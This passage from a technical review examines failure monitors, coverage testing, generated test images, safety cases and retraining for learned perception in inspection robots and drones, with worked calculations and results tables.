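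The other Mahalanobis accuracies, for successes and known failures, are exactly 90% at the 90% threshold and 95% at the 95% threshold, but no whole number of videos out of 45 or 37 gives these percentages. Because they match the chosen percentiles, they may describe the calibration rather than the test.

### Zooming in or coming back later

The group also ran the monitor on a Spot robot with several gauges in an office. The camera took two frames of each gauge, and the robot's response depended on the monitor's label. After a success, the robot waited for the command to continue to the next gauge. After a known failure, it recorded the gauge and planned to return after visiting all the others. When a distant gauge was blurry and the monitor labelled it out-of-distribution (OOD), the robot zoomed in and checked again.

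Each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot had to send its pictures over a network to models on another computer. The two Spots at the Singapore chip plant each average roughly 200 inspections a day, so this delay would add about 10 hours a day per robot. The whole system needs at most about 1.5 gigabytes of storage, and Ho and colleagues think it could run on the robot itself.

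The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but the paper doesn't give an accuracy for it. Using only two frames also changes the score. The thresholds come from the largest error in a 10-second video, and the error of a single pair of frames will usually be smaller, so both models would accept more pictures than expected from the calibration.

The responses suited the problems in the office, but the same labels could call for different actions elsewhere:

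| Problem | Likely label | Response that could help |
|---|---|---|
| A person standing in front of the gauge | known failure | return later |
| A pipe in front of the gauge | known failure | move to another position |
| Blur because the gauge is far away | OOD | zoom in |
| Sunlight reflected in the glass | OOD | change the angle or return later |
| Dirt on the robot's own lens | OOD | clean the lens |

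Returning to the same spot would not help with the pipe, and zooming in would not help with the reflection. The OOD label only means that neither model recognises the picture. Zooming in worked because the designers already knew that blur was the likely cause.

A more detailed diagnosis would help the robot choose, but it is hard to get right. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested this on robots whose networks turn images and written instructions into movements. On a real robot, the method identified the correct type of failure in 54% of cases on tasks from its training, but in only 22% on new tasks. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

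*DiMuRe* (2026), a system that chooses a recovery based on its diagnosis, diagnosed only 35% of faults correctly, but it responded to 78% of them by raising an alarm or adjusting its target. The robot completed the task in about 95% of correctly diagnosed cases, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the recovery caused the success. Faults that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to overcome.

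When the diagnosis is doubtful, the robot can ask a person. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), the decision depends on the probability p that the robot's own diagnosis is correct. In a simple version of this idea, a wrong diagnosis wastes W minutes and a question takes A minutes of a person's time. The robot should then ask if

(1 − p) · W > A.

If a pointless return trip takes 10 minutes and a person needs 2 minutes to look at the picture, the robot should ask a person whenever p is below 0.8. For a safety-critical gauge, W must also include the harm from a delayed or wrong reading, so the robot should ask more often.

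In the research plan *Trustworthy Autonomy Without Human Intervention in Uncertain Domains*, Ho (2026) argues that a robot needs both failure classification, so that it can respond to common failures, and anomaly detection, because nobody can train it on every failure. Ho next intends to connect the monitor to the software that plans the robot's actions.

### One summer at two sites

Ho and colleagues recorded all their videos between 9 July and 8 August 2025. The calibration and test videos share the same sites, camera and summer light. This similarity makes it more plausible that they are exchangeable, as conformal prediction requires, but it also makes the test easier than a year of service at a new plant.

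The only new conditions in the test were viewing problems such as shadows, glare and blur, so the results can't show how the monitor would label steam, ice on the dial, cracked glass or an unfamiliar type of gauge. Some of these might resemble a known failure closely enough for the failure model to accept them. A needle stuck at a normal value would be worse, because the view is clear and the monitor would correctly label the reading a success. Finding that fault requires a second instrument or a record of earlier readings.

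Ho and colleagues acknowledge that changes in lighting, hardware or the operator's behaviour can also make old thresholds unreliable. If winter light or a worn camera raised every score, the robot would zoom in on gauge after gauge without any benefit. The group suggests detecting such drift with martingales, the betting method from the thruster studies, and letting the thresholds change over time.

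### Does the method work on other robots?

Prediction error has had mixed results elsewhere. The gauge monitor builds on *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, which used a single world model trained on successful runs. On a robot that handled cables in a data centre, prediction error caught 88% of the failures, and the model's uncertainty caught 95%. But the test had only nine failed runs, mostly dropped cables.

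A much larger test gave a very different result. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 320 failed and 80 successful runs of surgical tasks, half of them in simulation. Prediction error caught only 20% of the failures with a wrist camera and 23% with a fixed camera, while model uncertainty caught 4% and 2%. The paper's own score caught 96% with the wrist camera, with false alarms in 2.5% of the successful runs.

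All three scores came from the same world model, which learns to turn random noise into a plausible view of the next moment, given the recent views and the robot's commands. To score a real picture, the software runs this process backwards. A normal picture should lead back to typical noise, and an abnormal one to very unusual noise. Prediction error compares the picture with one predicted outcome, so it can penalise a normal picture that differs from that prediction. This could matter for gauges too, since a needle may swing either way.

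The surgical study set each threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs. The equivalent threshold for gauge reading detected no out-of-distribution gauges, so a threshold that works for one score and robot may be useless for another.

Huang and colleagues warn that their score can weaken if the earlier pictures were already abnormal, because the model then predicts more of the same. A gauge that is blurred from the first frame could cause this. Adding a second score computed from each picture alone raised detection with the fixed camera from 46% to 64% without adding false alarms. They think a dedicated check may be enough for simple faults such as a frozen camera. Prediction error caught only 5 of 20 such cases across the two views.

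Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, ran the published gauge software on simulated household and tabletop tasks. They used only the success model and reported the best of its scores for each set of tasks:

| Average length of a successful run | AUROC, gauge method | AUROC, Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| 253 steps | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 1,484 steps | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 8,557 steps | 0.61 | 0.76 |

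The gauge method was nearly as good as Foresight on short tasks but much worse on the longest ones. In a long task, the same picture can be normal at one stage and show a failure at another. For example, an object should be on the table before the robot tries to lift it, but not afterwards. Foresight uses the robot's planned actions and the earlier part of the run, and it also learned from failed runs. Pointing a camera at a gauge is a short task, so the gauge method's weakness matters less there than it would for a robot that has to open a cabinet first.

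Other monitors check the robot's actions as well as its pictures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* combines a score for unfamiliar views with uncertainty about the next action. It scores views over a short period rather than individually, because newer policies can often cope with a brief unfamiliar view. Sentinel, a monitor in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, has one detector for erratic movements and another for steady movements that don't advance the task. According to the thesis, these two categories may not cover every failure. Ho and colleagues couldn't use scores based on the policy's actions, because a person steered the camera.

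### General-purpose models that read the gauge

A robot can also give the picture to a general vision-language model, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which can also count objects and check whether a job is finished. DeepMind added instrument reading after working with Boston Dynamics. The model zooms in on the picture, marks points such as the needle and the scale, and runs code to calculate the reading. Graesser and Xu's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (2026) reports that the model read 93% of instruments correctly, or 86% without the zooming and code. The previous version read 23% correctly. DeepMind has since introduced a newer robotics model, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer* (2026).

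The 93% can't be compared with the gauge monitor's 91%, because the first is the share of correct readings and the second is the share of videos sorted into the right class. DeepMind's announcement doesn't give separate results for glare or blocked dials, or report how often the model declines to give a reading when the needle isn't visible. An operator would need that last figure, because giving a plausible number for an unreadable dial is what Ho and colleagues call a known failure.

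Moving needles were harder for general models. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on videos of circular, linear and Vernier scales with the indicator moving at different speeds. The models had trouble following the needle and interpreting the scale, and the paper judged them too unreliable for safety-critical monitoring. Newer models may do better. Until someone tests them on moving needles, a robot could take several readings a few seconds apart and send the pictures to a person if the values disagree.

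## Testing coverage before deployment and retraining afterwards

Engineers can stage many of the conditions that defeat an inspection robot, such as glare and murky water, before deploying it. For work at sea, a simulator is usually the cheapest place to do this. A campaign there often costs more than $130,000 per mission, according to Marine Technology News' *SeaBot Maritime, GRi Simulations and Frontier Robotics Feature Human-AI Autonomous Maritime Training* (2026), an April article about a simulated inspection of an offshore wind farm. SeaBot Maritime, a training company, developed the simulation with the simulator maker GRi Simulations, the robotics company Frontier Robotics and King's College London. The project had a grant of up to £200,000, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

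### The offshore wind simulator

The simulator places corrosion, marine growth, damaged anodes and cable defects at random on monopiles, which a small ROV then inspects. Users can change the sea state, current, turbidity and sonar noise. They can also make the camera fail or the autopilot degrade, to rehearse taking over in an emergency. Frontier Robotics connected its own navigation software to the simulator and tested route planning, localisation, obstacle avoidance, and partly and fully autonomous inspections.

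The article gives no success rates, collision counts or comparisons with a real dive. Its main finding is a statement by SeaBot's chief executive, Gordon Meadow, that one operator can safely oversee several ROVs. Meadow also spoke about the project at a conference that month, but the announcement, ITEC's *Evolving human-AI competencies* (2026), contains no data either.

This is less surprising given that the project was meant to stop experienced operators from losing their skills as AI takes over routine work, according to King's College London's *King's scientists receive government funding to enable smooth transition to an AI-powered future* (2025). It did not aim to measure a defect detector's errors, which would also require realistic pictures. Another British simulator, VDARE, uses images of real offshore structures taken with Frontier's camera, as Marine Technology News' *Frontier Robotics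 Secures First Commercial Sale With ORE Catapult* reports. Even with such images, success in a simulator would still need to be confirmed in water, since a steering policy that passed in simulation missed every waypoint in a real tank.

### From a list of conditions to a coverage measure

The simulator's settings are a convenient example of an operational design domain (ODD). Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines an ODD by its operating parameters and the range and distribution of each. The range of one parameter can depend on another. For example, an underwater ODD might allow a camera distance of 3 metres in clear water but only 1 metre in murky water.

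Suppose that turbidity, current, sea state and sonar noise each have three levels (low, medium and high), and the fault has four types. The number of full combinations is

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 324.

Testing every combination is possible in a simulator but hardly possible at sea. A less demanding goal is to include every pair of levels, such as high turbidity with a damaged anode. The four three-level factors form six pairs of factors, each with 9 pairs of levels, which gives 54. The fault forms 12 pairs with each of these four factors, which adds 48 and brings the total to 102.

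*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid combinations of a chosen size that a dataset contains. For pairs, this is

coverage = different pairs in the dataset / valid pairs.

Each image or mission has five settings, so it has 10 pairs of settings. Software lists the pairs for every image or mission, removes the duplicates and divides the number left by the total, 102. Engineers first have to remove impossible pairs from that total. For example, if a high sea state always made the sonar noisy, no dataset could contain a high sea state with low noise.

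An operator might collect images only on calm days, with low current, a low sea state and low or medium turbidity, but with every noise level and fault. The dataset would then cover at most 45 of the 102 pairs (44%), however many images it contained.

Twelve well-chosen missions can cover all 102 pairs. Fewer would not be enough, because turbidity and fault alone form 12 pairs and each mission includes only one of them. In this plan, each cell gives the current, sea state and sonar noise, in that order:

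| Fault | Low turbidity | Medium turbidity | High turbidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion | low, low, low | medium, medium, medium | high, high, high |
| Marine growth | medium, high, low | high, low, medium | low, medium, high |
| Anode damage | high, medium, medium | low, high, high | medium, low, low |
| Cable defect | medium, low, high | high, medium, low | low, high, medium |

The 12 missions include only 120 of the 324 possible combinations of three settings. If a detector misses damaged anodes only when turbidity and current are both high, this plan will not reveal it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of software failures. Testing only pairs would find fewer, and the percentage may not hold for neural networks because those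 studies examined software in general.

### What full coverage can hide

A pair of conditions counts as covered after a single image, which is far too little to train or test a detector. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a study of aircraft, therefore first checks whether the data reflect the distribution and density of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), then whether the combinations are complete.

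The score also depends on where engineers set the boundaries between levels. If all the images come from water with turbidity of 0 to 5 NTU, boundaries at 2 and 5 would give two covered levels out of three, while boundaries at 5 and 20 would give one. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that safety standards require good coverage but leave such boundaries to field-specific standards or expert judgement.

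The worst gap is a factor that nobody listed. Suppose that the dataset covers all 102 pairs, but every image comes from a clean lens. Coverage is 100%, because the calculation leaves out lens fouling. If someone adds fouling as a sixth factor with three levels, it forms 48 new pairs with the other factors, and the clean images cover 16 of them. The score falls to 118/150, or 79%, for the same images. Engineers can't identify missing factors from the score, so they have to look for them in accident reports, maintenance records and failed surveys, much as pipeline companies had to work out which "essential variables" to list under API 1163.

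A related measure compares a new survey with the training data instead of with the whole ODD, by calculating the share of the survey's pairs that never occur in training. If 15 of a survey's 60 pairs are missing from the training set, the result is 25%. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* suggests using this measure to predict when a model will transfer poorly and to choose new images for retraining. Calculating it requires a record of the conditions in which the robot took each image, but no defect labels.

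### Generated test images

A dataset with gaps needs more images, and diving for them is expensive. Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, generate test images from existing video with a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a network that learns the density σ at each point of a scene and the colour c of that point from each direction. To calculate one pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene and adds up

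C = ∫ T(t) · σ(t) · c(t) dt,

where T(t) is the probability that the ray reaches distance t without hitting anything. The software can do this for camera positions that the real camera never occupied, so it can imitate a current that pushes the vehicle sideways.

Nobody has labelled these new pictures, so the test checks consistency instead of accuracy. A classifier should give the same answer if the camera moves slightly and the same object stays in view. A component can pass this kind of test, called metamorphic testing, even if it is consistently wrong.

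Weihl and colleagues built ten scenes, each from at least 300 images. Five show underwater walls with marine growth, and five show vehicles such as a truck and a bicycle. They tested four image classifiers and four components that find distinctive points in an image, the first step when a robot locates itself by camera. They did not test a complete localisation system or a detector that draws boxes.

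For the underwater scenes, the main measure was repeatability, the share of points that reappear within 2 pixels of where the change of view should put them. In one example, SuperPoint, a learned point finder, scored only 0.37 after a large camera movement. Some of that loss may come from the calculation, which treats the wall as flat even though growth that sticks out would shift by a different amount. In a vehicle scene, the classifier MobileNet gave the label "trash can" with 53% confidence after the same kind of movement.

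Weihl and colleagues compared the new views with real photographs altered in simpler ways, by changing the brightness, adding a patch of noise, or adding black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. The new views caused more inconsistencies on some measures but not all. They also take longer to make. Two graphics cards took about 1.5 hours to train a scene and then produced 2.4 images per second at the size used in the tests, compared with about 300 per second for the simple changes.

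A bad rendering can look like a failure of the component being tested. Before moving the camera, the group compared real photographs with rendered copies from the same position. In 38 of 48 comparisons, a component's consistency was significantly related to the quality of the rendering. An engineer should run this check first and subtract the failures it finds from those found after moving the camera. The method also cannot fill every gap in coverage, because a NeRF reproduces the scene it learned. It can show a known wall from a new angle, but not a form of corrosion that was never on the wall.

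In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) altered photographs directly instead of using a 3D model. They tested six small changes on 30 underwater images, including rotating them by up to 5 degrees, zooming by up to 30% and shifting them by up to 3%. The task was to count animals, plants, objects and rubbish. With random settings, a single change altered the counts from BLIP, an older open model, in 38% of cases, and all six together altered them in 59%.

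A search algorithm that looked for small changes with large effects raised the first figure to 93%. The search is useful for finding weaknesses, but because it selects for failures, the 93% is a poor estimate of how often BLIP would fail on a dive. Some changed counts may also be correct. If zooming in pushes a fish out of the picture, the count should fall, but the test treats any difference as an error.

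### A flight test of an ODD monitor

Tests before deployment only help if the robot then stays within the tested conditions. Torens and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built a runtime monitor to check this and flew it on a six-rotor drone. The drone's learned component detects people on a landing site. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second, camera angles within 10 degrees of vertical and positions inside a marked area. They chose these limits based on the available training data and engineering judgement.

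The drone made 12 flights over an airfield with mannequins in place of people, and recorded 6,993 images. Six flights deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. The group labelled 587 images at random and measured the detector's accuracy:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Within the limits for height, speed and camera angle | 0.96 | 0.87 |

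Simple checks on height, speed and angle made the remaining detections much more reliable, without any analysis of the images. But the size of the improvement depends on how many bad flights the group chose to make, and a normal mission would have fewer. The test also can't show whether 50 metres is the right limit, because the group planned no flights at heights between 40 and 80 metres. Even under approved conditions, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins (a recall of 0.87).

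On the last flight, the group stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The height, speed and camera angle were all within the limits, so the ODD monitor did not flag a problem. A second monitor measured four properties of each image. Brightness, saturation and entropy (used here as a measure of contrast) were much the same as on other flights, but the amount of edges was far lower, at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it.

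Any threshold between those two values would have separated the taped flight perfectly. A thin film of dirt would probably score between them. Torens and colleagues also propose combining the four properties with the Mahalanobis distance, the score that seemed to overfit in the gauge monitor. Overfitting is less of a risk here because a covariance matrix for four features has only 10 distinct entries.

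The monitor showed its warnings to a person on the ground and was not connected to the autopilot. The group recommends several warning levels before the drone leaves its ODD, so the pilot has time to react.

### Guidance from York and DNV

A model can fail even when the robot stays inside its operational design domain (ODD). Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of gap within the ODD. In the first, the training data are missing or wrong, as with a traffic sign that appears in very few images. In the second, the data are there but the model has not learned from them, perhaps because of poor training settings. Coverage measures can reveal missing data, but finding the second kind of gap requires testing the model on labelled images and counting its errors under each condition.

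The York review makes these checks part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers start with the dangers to the whole system and work out what each learned component must do to avoid them. The training data should be complete, accurate and balanced, and help make the model robust. Independent testers then verify the model on a dataset that its developers could not use for training.

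Work on the safety case continues after deployment. A monitor has to check that the assumptions made during design still hold, and an update strategy should state how to respond immediately to an alarm, how to judge how serious the problem is and how to fix it. Many of the monitors tested on inspection robots have no such strategy beyond warning the operator.

DNV, a Norwegian company that sets rules for ships and checks that they comply, takes a similar approach in its recommended practice *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (DNV-RP-0671), first published in 2023. DNV asks for explicit claims about the whole system, not only the model, supported by arguments and evidence throughout the system's life. The recommended practice is guidance, so it binds a company only if a contract or another rule refers to it. Yousaf and colleagues, who include a DNV researcher, describe a wider shift towards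 continuous assurance based on test and operating data.

### EU duties

Two EU laws could apply to an inspection robot, depending on what its learned components do. One is the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess machinery in which self-evolving, machine-learned components perform safety functions, such as stopping before the robot hits a person.

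The AI Act sets stricter duties for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Its preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example, so software that decides whether a gas pipe is safe might qualify. A detector that only sorts photographs for an inspector has a better case for exemption. The duties include representative data, automatic logs, human oversight and adequate accuracy and robustness. They were due to start in 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

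For systems that keep learning in use, the Act also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs become inputs for its later operation. Retraining an inspection model on its own labels can easily create such a loop.

### Retraining on the model's own labels

Robots collect many images in the field, but few of them have correct labels. The easiest solution is to let the model label the new images itself and train on the result. Suppose the model gives a blistered coating a 70% probability of being sound and a 30% probability of being corroded, and so labels it "sound". The usual training penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. Its slope with respect to the gap between the "sound" and "corroded" scores is −(1 − p), which is always negative, so training widens the gap whether or not the label is right. If the gap grows from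 0.85 to 1.85, the probability of corrosion falls from 30% to 14%. An operator who sends everything above 20% to an inspector would then miss a blister that would have been caught before retraining.

Abbassi and colleagues tried to break this loop in their factory study with two filters, one for low confidence and one for images unlike the training data. They tested the filters on 356 images of popsicle sticks and 455 of glass bottles, all from production periods when the models were performing poorly.

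The confidence filter did little for the bottles. It accepted 96% of the images, and about a third of the accepted labels were wrong. The second filter, which works from a neural network's summary of each image and a colour histogram, rejected far more of them. These are the results with both filters, as shares of all production images:

| | Popsicle sticks | Glass bottles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, accepted | 50.3% | 31.4% |
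| Wrong label, accepted | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| Wrong label, rejected | 14.9% | 27.3% |
| Correct label, rejected | 26.0% | 35.9% |

The study's headline figure, that less than 9% of wrongly labelled data remained, is a share of all images, not of the wrong labels. About 37% of the wrong labels on popsicle sticks and 17% of those on bottles got past both filters. In both cases, about 15% of the labels the model then trained on were wrong.

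Filtering still helped. These are the F1 scores before and after retraining, in per cent:

| Model | Sticks, original images | Sticks, production | Bottles, original images | Bottles, production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.2 | 45.8 | 93.3 | 76.6 |
| Retrained on all new images | 91.7 | 48.8 | 80.2 | 71.4 |
| Retrained on filtered images | 88.0 | 59.7 | 93.8 | 79.1 |

Retraining on all the bottle images made the model worse on both old and new ones, while retraining on only the filtered images improved it slightly. For the sticks, the model retrained on filtered images gained 14 points in production but lost 5 on the original images, which took it below 90%, the engineering team's minimum for deployment. Abbassi and colleagues still recommend using it because they expect future images to resemble the recent ones. The production scores are probably slightly too high, since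 the test included the images used for retraining.

For inspection robots, the causes of the failures matter more than the scores. A damaged printer had begun to smudge the sticks, a defect that was missing from the training data. The bottles had a new kind of open mark, and the lighting had also changed. The filters discarded most of the bottles with the new mark, so the model adapted to the lighting but learned almost nothing about the defect. Abbassi and colleagues acknowledge that repeating the process would not teach the model a new type of defect, and they planned to study anomaly detection next. On a ship's hull, the same filters could help a detector adapt to different lamps while discarding every image of an unfamiliar form of corrosion.

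### Learning from mistakes

To learn from its mistakes, a model needs information from an outside source. Some components get it automatically. The driving monitor that Lin and colleagues tested can retrain on its worst predictions because the car's real position is available a few steps later. A network that replaces missing Doppler beams can do the same whenever all four beams are working. A corrosion detector needs an inspector, an ultrasonic measurement or a clearer picture of the same place, because the next photograph doesn't show whether the last label was right.

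A person should therefore first label the images that the filters reject, much as Marnet chose pipeline images by the network's uncertainty. But choosing only uncertain or unusual images would leave out confident mistakes, just as digging only at reported hard spots could not reveal the one at Danville. An inspector should also check a random sample of the images in which the detector found nothing. If 300 randomly chosen images from this group contain no missed defect, and the inspector makes no mistakes, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the rest contain one.

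Before the new model goes into service, engineers should test it on the original test images, to see where its performance has dropped, and on held-out labelled images from a recent survey. If the monitor uses the model's internal features, they also have to reset the monitor's threshold with a new calibration set, because retraining changes those features and therefore the monitor's scores.
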